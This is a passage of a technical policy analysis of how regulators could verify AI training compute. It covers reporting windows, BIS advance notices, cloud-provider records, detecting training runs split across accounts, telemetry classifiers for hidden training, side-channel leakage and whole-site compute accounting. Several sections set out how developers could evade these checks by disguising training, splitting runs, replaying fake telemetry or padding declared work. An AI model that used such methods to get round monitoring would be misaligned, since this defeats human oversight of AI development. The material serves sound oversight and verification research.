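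The length of the window also affects how accurately a regulator can separate one run from the work before and after it. Suppose the totals are not labeled by model, but the regulator knows from other records when the 69-day run began and ended. The run used all the chips, and other jobs kept the cluster equally busy before and after. The total for the windows that fall entirely within the run is a minimum for its compute, and the total for all the windows it overlapped is a maximum.

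| | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the cluster can perform in one window | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Average delay in detection, using running totals | 12 hours | 15 days | 45 days |
| Delay for the 69-day run | Under a day | 7 days | 67 days |
| Possible compute of that run, using unlabelled totals | 1.18 to 1.21 × 10^26 | 1.04 to 2.07 × 10^26 | 0 to 3.11 × 10^26 |

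The quarterly totals can't show whether the run passed the threshold, because neither quarter falls entirely within the run. The monthly totals give a wide range, but its minimum is above 10^26, so the run must have passed the threshold. A run with different dates might not contain two full months, and the monthly totals could then be inconclusive too. The regulator could narrow all these ranges by dividing each total according to the number of days the run took up, but it would have to assume that utilisation was the same for every job.

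Shorter windows generally reveal more about a company's schedule, but how much more depends on how busy the site is. If the example cluster stands idle between runs, even a quarterly total can reveal when a run started. Anyone who knows that the cluster performs 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP a day can work out that a total of 6 × 10^25 represents about 35 days' work. If the next quarter's total is the same, the obvious guess is a single 70-day run that started 35 days before the end of the first quarter. At a site that is always busy, quarterly totals barely change and reveal almost nothing about individual runs, though daily totals might still show a change in utilisation when one job replaced another.

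Sending daily totals only once a quarter would limit the harm from a leak, because the schedule would already be partly out of date. It would also keep the small edge error of daily windows, but the regulator would wait longer for the data. If the company adds noise, window length also changes how many separate figures the noise has to protect.

### What advance notice adds

Even a daily total covers only work that has already happened. The BIS proposal also required companies to report planned training, which could have given the government time to act before it began. A company planning to start a large run on 1 June would have had to include it in its notice of 15 April, 47 days earlier. If BIS had sent its questions immediately, the answers would have been due on 15 May, more than two weeks before the run started.

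A forecast also helps the regulator check later reports. If a company declares a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the example cluster, the regulator can expect it to take about 69 days. If later totals show 100 days of full use, the regulator can ask what the cluster was used for during the other 31. The BIS proposal did not require later totals, so BIS could have made this comparison only if it chose to ask for them.

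Quarterly notices can still miss runs that a company plans shortly before they start. If a company decided on 20 April to begin training on the example cluster on 1 May, the model would pass 10^26 FLOP on 27 June, 18 days before the next notice was due. The proposal was also unclear about what that notice should contain. According to the explanatory text in the Federal Register, reports would cover activities in the past quarter as well as future plans, but the rule itself required companies to identify activities planned for the next six months. A company whose run had already finished might have concluded that it had nothing to list.

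Forecasts can also be wrong. A run planned at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not have needed a notice, but six extra days on the example cluster would take it over the threshold. The EU's two-week notification deadline does not depend on a quarterly date. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring regular forecasts and a prompt update whenever a plan changes.

The proposal would also have required a company that filed a notice to report any further large runs or clusters in each of the next seven quarters, or confirm that it had none. A company that concealed a run during that time would have had to make a false statement, which is probably easier to punish than a missing report. But as worded, the rule placed no such duty on a company that had never filed a notice, so BIS could not have inferred anything from its silence.

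Advance notice exposes a company more than a report on past work does, because competitors could still respond to the plans it reveals. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act would have barred the government from disclosing it unless the President determined that withholding it was contrary to the national defence.

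## Cloud providers' records: adding up one customer's workloads

The EU's compute figure and the proposed US notices both come from the company that trains the model. But many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which keep their own records. Heim and colleagues propose that authorities use those records to check what developers declare.

Under this proposal, a provider would store usage data, most of which it already has, and could give high-level figures to an authority on request. It would also compare the data with what its customers say they are doing. If a developer claims to have rented a cluster to train several small models, the provider would check whether the pattern of use fits and flag any mismatch for investigation. Providers could limit what reaches the government by reporting only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

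### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues sort the records by how much they reveal about a customer's work. Their account of what providers collect is based on published privacy policies and six interviews with providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024, so practice may have changed since.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Booking and billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, to charge customers |
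| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between servers | Generally yes, to maintain the service |
| Node (a single server) | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do, using existing tools |
| The customer's own work | Code, training data, hyperparameters | No, by design |

Customers can hardly falsify the billing data, because the provider measures it. They could change the cluster and node readings by running their jobs differently, but this would usually make the jobs less efficient.

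Providers bill for on-demand servers by periods ranging from seconds to hours, so their billing records are detailed enough to produce daily totals. Reservations last from days to months, and their records show that a customer had the chips but not whether it used them.

These records don't normally include a count of operations. Many chips have counters that could supply one, but Heim and colleagues say collecting this much data on an individual customer is unusual. It is also difficult when the customer rents a bare machine and installs all the software itself. A provider's FLOP total is therefore normally an estimate based on chips, hours and utilisation, like the EU's hardware method.

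### Who can demand the records

US law probably lets the government require usage totals but not the customer's code and data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, compares totals to the list of numbers a telephone customer has dialled, which the Supreme Court does not treat as private because the phone company records it for its own business. Encrypted files are more like the conversation itself. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to build a way to decrypt them would probably violate the provider's freedom of speech. Courts have not settled how far privacy rights cover data stored in the cloud, so these conclusions are predictions.

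The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 went beyond compute totals. It would have required cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Lu points out that a provider might have to inspect the customer's data to judge what a model could do. Providers would not need to do this under a rule that required them to report only FLOP and dates.

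The EU has a more basic difficulty, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues conclude that the Commission would need cooperation from other governments or a way to enforce EU law abroad. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud providers for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This might help honest developers near the threshold, but dishonest ones would presumably not request the data.

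A provider's records are also less useful as an independent check if the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as they often are at the frontier, because both then gain from a false report. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers and, in some cases, conducting direct inspections.

### Why booked capacity is only an upper bound

A provider can multiply the number of chips a customer booked by their peak speed and the hours booked to find the most computation the customer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this a "compute budget". The customer might have used it for one training run, for several, or for running finished models. The budget is therefore an upper bound on any single run at that provider, even if nobody knows what the customer was doing.

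Suppose a customer books 20,000 chips of the example cluster's type for 60 days. At peak speed, the chips could perform 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, so the booking alone does not quite rule out a run of 10^26. Cluster-level network records show that the largest group of chips working together numbered 10,000 and ran for 30 days, which lowers the bound for a single workload to 2.6 × 10^25. If node-level records show that those chips ran at 35 per cent utilisation, the bound falls to 9.1 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold.

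The provider still would not know whether the group was training a model, or whether a later job continued from the same weights. Erben and colleagues note that even direct measurements give only an upper bound on the compute used in a customer's training run. The measurements include every operation the chips performed, whether or not it contributed to training.

Many providers would assume a typical utilisation instead of using the peak speed. This gives a more realistic estimate but not an upper bound, because a skilled customer may exceed the assumed utilisation. At an assumed 40 per cent, the same booking comes to 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer who achieved 50 per cent would have performed 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

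An upper bound works well for ruling customers out. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. That looks too high, because at about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, roughly the H100's peak for 16-bit numbers, 38,000 chips would be enough at the same utilisation over the same period. With either figure, a provider could rule out most of its customers using billing data alone.

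Providers could also use the bound to give early warning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold. For the example cluster's chips, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 69 million chip-hours. A customer renting the whole cluster would trigger the warning at half the threshold after 29 days.

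### Customers that mainly serve models

The bound is much less useful for a large customer that runs finished models for the public. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the providers that allocate training clusters also serve users' requests, so both kinds of work can appear in one customer's total.

A cloud customer could use 10^26 FLOP by running a model, without training anything. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to process one token, since running a model takes only the forward pass, so it reaches 10^26 FLOP after 250 trillion tokens. If 50 million people a day each used 50,000 tokens, counting both input and output, that would take 100 days.

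An estimate based on bookings can exceed 10^26 FLOP when the chips performed far fewer. Chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so their utilisation can be low. If the example cluster served users at 10 per cent utilisation for 90 days, it would perform 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that assumed 40 per cent utilisation would report 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP.

To compare the total with a training threshold, the provider has to separate training from other work. Heim and colleagues think this is probably feasible for large workloads, though doing it accurately is a separate problem.

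### Finding a run divided among several accounts

A developer might also divide a large run among accounts or providers so that no single record passes the threshold. The parts could run one after another or at the same time. A provider can fairly easily add up a customer's work across its own data centres, but it cannot see what that customer does elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues thought the threshold would discourage developers from splitting a training run across providers. If a new model needed ten times the threshold, its developer would have to find more than ten providers to keep each part below the limit. But a developer could split a run only slightly above the threshold between just two providers. The argument also assumed a threshold just above the largest existing models, and a fixed threshold does not stay there as training budgets grow.

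Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose adding the parts back together. Their method depends on several assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can support frontier training.
- Providers can record each workload's computation, duration and network use without reading the customer's code.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
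- They share information about large workloads with each other or with a central body, using customer identifiers that could replace legal names.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

The fourth assumption is the most demanding. Seferis and Fist consider the difficulty mainly political, because governments would have to agree on common rules. Customers may also object to sharing for commercial reasons, because it could show one provider how much they buy from another. If providers reported to a central body, they would not need to see each other's figures.

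The identifiers must also connect related companies. If two subsidiaries of one developer appear as unrelated customers, the method will add up their workloads separately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore lists each customer's ultimate owners among the details a provider should verify.

### Screening each workload

The method begins with an algorithm that decides which workloads are worth adding up. It goes through these steps:

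1. Ask the customer what the workload is. If the customer says it is training, label it "training".
2. Otherwise, compare the workload with three limits: total FLOP, FLOP/s and the speed of the network links between servers.
3. If it reaches all three limits, label it "training".
4. If it reaches one or two, label it "potentially training".
5. If it reaches none, label it "non-training".

Seferis and Fist suggest a screening level of 10^24 FLOP for a legal threshold of 10^26. The level has to be much lower than the threshold because a large run may consist of many smaller workloads. To keep every workload below 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to split a 10^26 run into more than 100 parts, and the speed limits might still catch them. The example cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

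Applying the same ratio to the EU's threshold of 10^25 would lower the screening level to 10^23, which the example cluster would reach in 83 minutes. The provider would then have to keep records of many fairly ordinary jobs.

Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because a provider can investigate a workload it wrongly suspects, while a missed training run may never be discovered. They also argue that disguising a training run can add activity to the workload but cannot remove the computation that training requires.

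### Adding up the workloads

A further algorithm then looks for combinations that could belong to one run. It works on one customer at a time:

1. Find the start of the customer's earliest workload and the end of its latest.
2. Take every possible time interval between those dates and collect the suspected training workloads in it.
3. Add up the FLOP of workloads that follow one another. Flag the customer for inspection if the sum reaches the legal threshold or if the average speed reaches the FLOP/s limit.
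4. Find workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. Add those up and apply the same two tests.
5. Combine the successive and simultaneous workloads, and test them again.

Suppose a customer runs three two-month training jobs in a row. The first and third use 4 × 10^25 FLOP each at one provider, and the second uses 3 × 10^25 at another. Neither provider's total reaches 10^26 FLOP. If the providers share an identifier for the customer, the total over all six months is 1.1 × 10^26, and the method flags the customer. Because the method tests every interval, the result does not depend on where a calendar quarter ends.

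The published steps add up only the workloads labelled "potentially training", but the sums clearly have to include those labelled "training" too. The steps also cover only workloads that are running or booked. To detect a run carried out in stages, someone would also have to keep records of finished jobs, presumably for at least 18 months.

### How convincing the case is

Seferis and Fist argue from their assumptions that the method would work. They do not test it on real or simulated records, so nobody knows how many divided runs it would find or how many innocent customers it would flag.

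The FLOP/s limit alone suggests that the second number would be large. The limit would be low enough that a customer staying below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. For a 10^26 FLOP model, the limit would be roughly 10^18 FLOP/s, about what 2,000 to 2,600 of the example cluster's chips can perform. A job of that size would trigger an inspection even if it lasted only an hour. In the three-job example, the first job alone would flag the customer.

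This makes divided runs easier to detect, because one stage of a run computes about as fast as the whole. Seferis and Fist justify the false alarms by saying that only a few companies can afford frontier training. But many more can probably rent 2,600 chips, so a regulator might have to rely mainly on the sums, which flag fewer customers.

Even the sums would flag some ordinary developers. A customer that averages 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP of suspected training a month, a little over three days' work on the example cluster, reaches 10^26 FLOP in 18 months, though it might have used that compute to train dozens of small models.

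*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. The objection is only partly fair, because the screening step depends on a workload's size and speed and does not need to recognise training. But someone still has to work out which flagged customers were training a large model, and a good disguise would make that harder.

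Seferis and Fist note that the method fails when training is split into parts that run at the same time and exchange almost no data. They doubted that this would work at the frontier, because the experiments they cite, from 2023 and 2024, used small models and only 32 chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that methods needing less communication have made splitting training this way significantly more feasible, but expresses uncertainty about how likely anyone is to try it.

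### What monthly totals per customer can still show

Seferis and Fist's method needs a record for each workload. A regulator might instead receive each provider's monthly FLOP total for each customer, which would reveal less about the customer's business and still allow some of the checks.

| Check | With monthly totals only |
|---|---|
| Sum of successive workloads | Works roughly, as an upper bound |
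| Average FLOP/s | Works over a month, but misses short bursts |
| Screening single workloads at 10^24 FLOP | Lost |
| Speed of network links | Lost |
| Data exchanged between simultaneous workloads | Lost |

The regulator can add successive months and combine providers, as long as the identifiers match. If every provider reports and none understates its totals, the sum will include any large run. But it will also include everything else the customer did. Suppose the customer with three training jobs also uses 10^25 FLOP a month to serve models. Its running total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP after four months, although training accounts for only 7 × 10^25 of that.

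A monthly average can miss short bursts of computing, but this matters little. If a customer uses the whole example cluster for one day a month, the customer's monthly average is below the FLOP/s limit, and reaching 10^26 FLOP at that rate would take almost five years. The monthly average therefore avoids some false alarms from short jobs without missing a run that could finish in a useful time.

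Losing the data-exchange records is more serious. If two providers each report 6 × 10^25 FLOP for the same customer over the same three months, the customer may have trained one model across both sites or a separate model at each. A regulator that treats all simultaneous work as one run will flag many large customers. If it never combines simultaneous work, it can miss a run split between two providers.

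Providers could supply some of the information missing from the totals by screening workloads and reporting a separate monthly sum for suspected training. They could also report how much data each customer moved in and out of the cluster, which Heim and colleagues say providers already meter. That figure would not show where the data went, but it could help the regulator choose which customers' detailed records to request.

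### Rules that fit a customer total better

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate each customer's total FLOP and report it twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor, with billing and utilisation records as support. It also calls for providers to share information, because a customer could otherwise split its work among them.

The proposal would use half-yearly totals to check possible limits on how much computing power restricted customers may receive. Training and serving models would both count toward such a limit, so the regulator would not need to separate them. The totals would be a very coarse test for large training runs.

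A threshold that counts all the compute used to develop and run a model could have the same advantage. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses this approach because a model may become more capable when it uses more computation to answer a question. Cloud providers would report unusually heavy use of a model once it passed a set level above the model's training compute, unless the user was trusted or had permission. A customer's total would still have to be divided among its models, but the provider would no longer have to exclude the compute used to run them.

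## Readings taken every second on each chip: telling training from other work

A cloud provider could use telemetry, the routine readings from a chip's own sensors and counters, such as power draw and memory use, to separate training from the other work in a customer's total. Rahman and Tajdari tested this idea in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026) and found that nine such readings, taken once a second, are usually enough to tell whether a chip is training a model.

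### Nine readings and 1,404 runs

The readings come from a management library that NVIDIA supplies with its chips. They cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the data passing to and from the host computer. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip, but a more detailed profiling tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a job's running time, which makes it impractical for continuous use.

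Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop part to the B200 used in data centres. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 chip-hours in total and lasted less than three minutes on average. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised almost half of the training runs.

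Their classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts the data through a series of yes-or-no tests. It calculates 166 features, such as the average power draw, from 30 seconds of readings at a time. The version they propose for real use first determines whether the chip is doing AI work at all and then, if so, whether that work is training or inference.

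To test the classifier, they divided the runs into five groups, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all the windows from one run in the same group, because otherwise the classifier could have scored well by matching a test window to neighbouring windows in its training data.

| Measure | Result with 30-second windows |
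|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all windows labelled correctly) | 98.21% |
| Recall (share of training windows labelled as training) | 98.90% |
| False positives (share of other windows labelled as training) | 3.06% |
| Precision (share of "training" labels that are correct) | 97.39% |

With five-second windows, accuracy was still 98.15 per cent. It fell to 97.6 per cent when the researchers left a whole undisguised workload out of the classifier's training data and tested it on that workload. When they left out one chip model instead, the classifier was right every time on eight of the nine models and more than 99 per cent of the time on the other. Many of the same workloads had also run on the remaining chips, which made this test easier than it sounds. Disguise reduced detection to about 92 per cent on average when the training data contained no examples of that kind of disguise, and to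 less than half for the hardest kind.

The experiment used single machines with at most eight chips, and the largest model in the training runs had 70 billion parameters. It left out chips from other makers, including Google's. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to exchange so much data. That seems plausible, but a frontier run uses thousands of machines, and nobody has published the same test at that scale.

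### What an hourly average would lose

A reporting scheme might collect hourly or daily averages instead of readings for every second. Whether the classifier could work with averages depends on which features it relies on. Some features describe the level of a reading, such as mean power, and others describe how the reading changes within the window. Training tends to produce a regular rhythm because the chip repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and parameter update.

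| Feature | After averaging over an hour |
|---|---|
| Mean power, temperature and memory use | Survives |
| Total energy | Survives, as mean power multiplied by time |
| Ratio of power to processor activity | Survives approximately |
| Spread, minimum and maximum of each reading | Lost |
| Rhythm of power, memory use and processor activity | Lost |
| Growth of memory use during the first 30 seconds | Lost |
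| Number of switches between busy and idle | Lost |

The classifier's first step, which separates AI from other work, relies heavily on the levels of the readings. The second step relies on their shape and rhythm, and ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed because these vary from chip to chip and an operator could imitate them. The classifier calculates 117 basic statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings. An hourly average would preserve only the nine means, and the second step does not use the means of power, memory or clock speed. Hourly reports might therefore still be enough to distinguish AI from video rendering, but they would probably be much less useful for distinguishing training from inference.

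A separate test by Rahman and Tajdari supports this. They ran 286 unusual configurations of non-training work on an H100 and measured how many operations each performed per byte of data moved from memory. Of these, 101 fell within the range for training. They deliberately chose difficult cases, so the overlap in everyday work may be smaller, but a single static figure is not enough to tell training from other work.

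Total energy looks more promising, but it can distinguish training from other work only if the regulator knows how many tokens the chip processed. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it, a difference that Rahman and Tajdari regard as a physical limit that no disguise can remove. But training on one million tokens takes roughly as much energy as serving three million with the same model, so a regulator who sees only the energy total cannot tell which happened.

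Their appendix tests nine window lengths from 5 to 120 seconds, and accuracy stayed between 98.15 and 99.0 per cent. A two-minute window still contains 120 values of each reading, whereas a two-minute average contains one, so these results don't show that hourly or daily averages would work. Rahman and Tajdari kept the sampling rate at about one reading per second throughout and list other rates as future work. Their runs lasted under three minutes on average, so they could hardly have tested hourly averages with this data.

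Readings taken once a minute would fall in between. Regular sampling can only identify cycles that last at least two sampling intervals. One reading per second can therefore identify cycles of two seconds or more, but one reading per minute cannot identify the many training cycles shorter than two minutes.

Hourly averages might also show a difference that short windows miss. Demand from users usually rises and falls over the day, while a training run keeps its chips busy all night. This could help distinguish training from a chatbot service, but not from bulk document processing that runs overnight.

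### How accurately a chip measures its own power

A reading labelled as one second's power may not cover the whole second. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power sensors in more than 70 NVIDIA chips, partly against an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power during only 25 per cent of the running time. For one program that ran for a third of a second on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

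Measuring power only a quarter of the time matters less for steady work, because the sample is still representative. It matters more if the power rises and falls in step with the sensor, because the readings can repeatedly catch the peaks or miss them. Yang and colleagues also found an error of about 5 per cent in either direction, whereas NVIDIA claimed 5 watts. On a chip drawing 700 watts, an error of 5 per cent is 35 watts. Averaging over a longer period would not remove the error if a particular chip's sensor always reads high.

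In 2023 NVIDIA added an option to report instantaneous power, but *PowerSensor3* (2025) still describes low sampling rates as a drawback of built-in sensors. These errors may not matter much for classification. Rahman and Tajdari compared the built-in readings with a smart plug on one desktop computer and found that, for ordinary workloads, each extra watt the chip reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall.

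Much faster sampling does not seem to improve accuracy on ordinary work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one H200 and recorded it almost ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models missing from the classifier's training data. At about 38,000 samples a second, accuracy was still 94.6 per cent. The three-way task is harder than separating training from everything else, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from the once-a-second readings. But each five-second recording contained nearly 50 million values, compared with 45 from the nine built-in readings over the same time.

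### From a label to a compute total

The classifier labels a chip's activity over a short period, but the label does not show how many FLOP the chip performed or which model it was training. To estimate a total, a regulator would have to apply the EU's hardware formula to the chip-hours labelled as training. NVIDIA's own "GPU utilisation" reading would not supply the utilisation figure that the formula needs. It measures the share of time the chip was running any program, so it can show 100 per cent while the chip works far below its peak speed.

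Small classification errors add up over such a long sum. Suppose the example cluster does no training, but the classifier mislabels 3.06 per cent of its work as training. The cluster performs 1.73 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the classifier would mislabel about 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The mislabelled total would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 189 days and the 10^26 threshold after a little over five years.

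A regulator could avoid this false alarm by counting how many chips have the label at the same time. If the errors are scattered at random, about 1,530 of the 50,000 chips would be wrongly labeled "training" at any moment, while a real run across the whole cluster would produce the label on about 49,450. A smaller run would be harder to distinguish from these errors. A run on 1,500 chips would roughly double the number of labels, and the regulator would have to notice that some chips kept the label for weeks.

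But the error rate of 3.06 per cent is an average over the workloads in the experiment, and the classifier might mislabel some kinds of inference most of the time and others never. If a site spent months running a kind that the classifier usually mislabels, the false total could pass 10^25 FLOP in little more than a week.

How far a regulator can trust a label also depends on how much of the work is training. Most of the runs in the experiment were training, which helps to explain the high precision. At a site where only 5 per cent of the windows are training, 1,000 windows would include 50 of training. The classifier would find about 49 of these and wrongly flag about 29 of the other 950. More than a third of the "training" labels would then be wrong, and the estimated training total would be over 50 per cent too high. Because the classifier gives a probability, a regulator could require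 a higher probability before accepting a label, but it would then miss more real training.

Even if every label were correct, adding up the compute labelled as training would not give the total that EU law requires. The European Commission counts compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, but a chip generating text would be correctly labelled as doing inference. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 4 × 10^24 to generate such data, the legal total is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, while the total labelled as training is below it. The labelled total can also be too high, since an abandoned experiment looks like training although the company need not count it.

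Labels would be more useful for checking a declaration. If a company says a group of chips spent the month serving users, but nearly all of them are labeled "training" for weeks, the regulator has good reason to investigate, whatever the exact FLOP total.

### Who controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. This is fairly reasonable when a developer rents chips from a cloud provider, because the provider can collect the readings itself and the customer controls only its own programs. The assumption is much weaker when the developer owns the data centre, because software the developer controls then reads the sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a developer could invent the readings or replay those from a permitted job, and no improvement to the classifier would help.

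Rahman and Tajdari say an owner-operated site would need three protections. The monitoring software must get the readings through a route the operator can't alter, the hardware must sign the readings so that nobody can replace them, and a secure start-up check must confirm that the monitoring software is the approved version. They leave the design of such hardware to others, so their accuracy figures apply to a site where these protections already work.

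An external probe avoids some of this difficulty, since the inspector owns it and the operator would have to change the work itself to change the signal. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested theirs on only one chip, and they say such probes would need physical access, protection against tampering and probably continuous monitoring on site. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a method for cases in which neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. It measures timing and memory behaviour to look for signs that a chip is busy, without relying on the manufacturer's counters. These signs are statistical, so the method would be a fallback and not a replacement for a trustworthy log.

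### What the readings give away

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because the readings contain no model weights, training data or hyperparameters. However, someone might still be able to infer some of this information from the readings. Of the things Shavit says a monitoring system must not reveal, hyperparameters are the most exposed, because a model's design affects how hard each part of a chip works.

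The most relevant evidence comes from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which used seven readings from each chip, five of which are also among Rahman and Tajdari's nine. The researchers collected 540 samples over about a minute, or nine a second, and tried to identify which of 26 known neural networks a chip was training. Their best classifier was right 93 per cent of the time.

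For that classifier, Tang and colleagues reduced each minute to 28 numbers that described how much each reading varied and how the readings moved together. These numbers did not depend on the order of the readings, so shuffling a minute's readings would not have hidden the network's identity. Averaging might have hidden it better, because two of the three most informative numbers in a related test were the variation in processor activity and the variation in power draw. An hourly average removes both, along with much of what a regulator would need to recognise training.

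The readings clearly contain some information about the model as well as the type of work, but the result does not mean that a rival could reconstruct a secret model from telemetry. The 26 networks were all known in advance, most were image models, and all were small by current standards. This kind of classifier can only choose from its list, so for an unfamiliar design it might at best find the nearest match. The accuracy may also be somewhat too high if chips from the same job appeared in both the training and test data.

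Summaries can reveal even more if they include details of the software. In *InferNet*, Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues (2023) identified with 100 per cent accuracy which of 90 network designs a chip was running, using totals that did not record the order of events. But their data, unlike Rahman and Tajdari's, included the names of the small programs that the chip ran, which come close to describing the network's layers. Accuracy also fell to 75 per cent when Anwar and colleagues trained and tested their method on different chips.

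Physical signals can reveal much finer detail when sampled quickly enough. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor near a chip's power cable and recovered the sequence of layers in a network and many of their settings. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, not on the numbers the chip was processing. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, did something similar with radio signals from up to six metres away. They identified layers with 97.6 per cent accuracy and estimated their settings with 94 per cent accuracy on consumer chips.

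Other researchers are trying to recover the contents as well as the structure. *Kraken* (2026) describes an attack that uses a chip's radio emissions to extract the extra weights a developer adds when fine-tuning a public model. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) investigates whether such emissions from small devices can reveal users' prompts and a model's answers.

These attacks do not show that once-a-second telemetry leaks the same information. Xiao and colleagues sampled their signal eight million times a second, and a chip could run all 12 layers of one of their test networks in a fraction of a second, so a reading taken every second would blur the layers together. The attacks matter more for external probes like Gargiulo and Kulp's, which record fast enough to capture that kind of detail, so developers may have the most reason to fear an inspector's probe that they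 can't tamper with.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists leakage of sensitive intellectual property among the problems that designers of monitoring hardware still have to solve. Rahman and Tajdari do not test what someone could infer about a model from their readings, and they do not provide a formal limit on such inferences, as differential privacy does.

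An operator could reduce the exposure by running the classifier on site and reporting only its results. The example cluster would produce about 39 billion readings a day. If trusted software labelled them in 30-second windows and then discarded them, the operator could report a single daily total of chip-hours of suspected training. The classifier would still have the benefit of per-second timing.

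The regulator would then have no way to check a doubtful label, so the operator should probably keep the readings for a while. At four bytes each, a day's readings would take up about 156 gigabytes, which a site of this size could easily store. An inspector could ask for a few chips' readings when the daily figure conflicted with a declaration, and the rest would not need to leave the site.

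## Accounting for a whole data centre: cluster totals and samples of single chips

An operator could report accurate labels for most of its chips and leave out the rest. Inspectors can look for the missing work through compute accounting. They add up the declared work they have checked, subtract the total from what all the site's chips could have done, and judge whether the remainder is big enough for a prohibited training run.

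This would be easy with exact figures. The example cluster performs 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. If the operator can prove that 9 × 10^25 was used for permitted work, the remaining 10^25 is enough for one undeclared model at the EU threshold. If it can prove 9.9 × 10^25, the remaining 10^24 is too little for such a model unless the operator continues training it in later months.

### Proving the declared work

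*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that operators keep a register of what their chips did. For a training run, the register holds saved copies of the weights, the training data, the settings and the random seed, which are enough to repeat the run. Inspectors would repeat a few short segments of the run in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results with the register. Baker and colleagues extend the method to other work. Inspectors could re-run a random sample of users' prompts, or repeat a physics simulation from one saved state to the next.

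A false register might still pass if an operator joined records from different training runs and presented them as a single run. The mismatch would appear only at the joins, which a random sample of segments would rarely include, so Baker and colleagues favour testing every segment with checks that need little compute.

The operator could also falsely account for the remainder by exaggerating how much computation its genuine work needed. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, submit code containing pointless calculations that it never carried out, or declare that a large model wrote answers that the operator could have predicted with less computation. Inspectors can look for duplicate jobs and ask for intermediate results that only the large model would produce. Baker and colleagues consider the pointless calculations the hardest of these to detect.

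### Estimating what the chips could have done

The amount of computation a site's chips perform is also uncertain, because no meter directly shows a chip's rate of computation. Baker and colleagues put utilisation at from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. They describe three ways to compare a site's capacity with its declarations.

The chip-hour method assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

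chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Over 58 days the example cluster provides about 69.4 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP account for 62.5 million of them, leaving a gap of 10 per cent. If the regulator assumes 36 per cent, four percentage points too low, the same declaration appears to account for all 69.4 million, which can hide an undeclared run. If it assumes 44 per cent, four points too high, an operator that declared everything appears to have a gap of 9 per cent, which can be mistaken for an undeclared run.

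The power method estimates operations from the electricity the chips used. The regulator multiplies the chips' power by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy and adds up the results over time. This efficiency varies with the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and how much data the chips move to and from memory.

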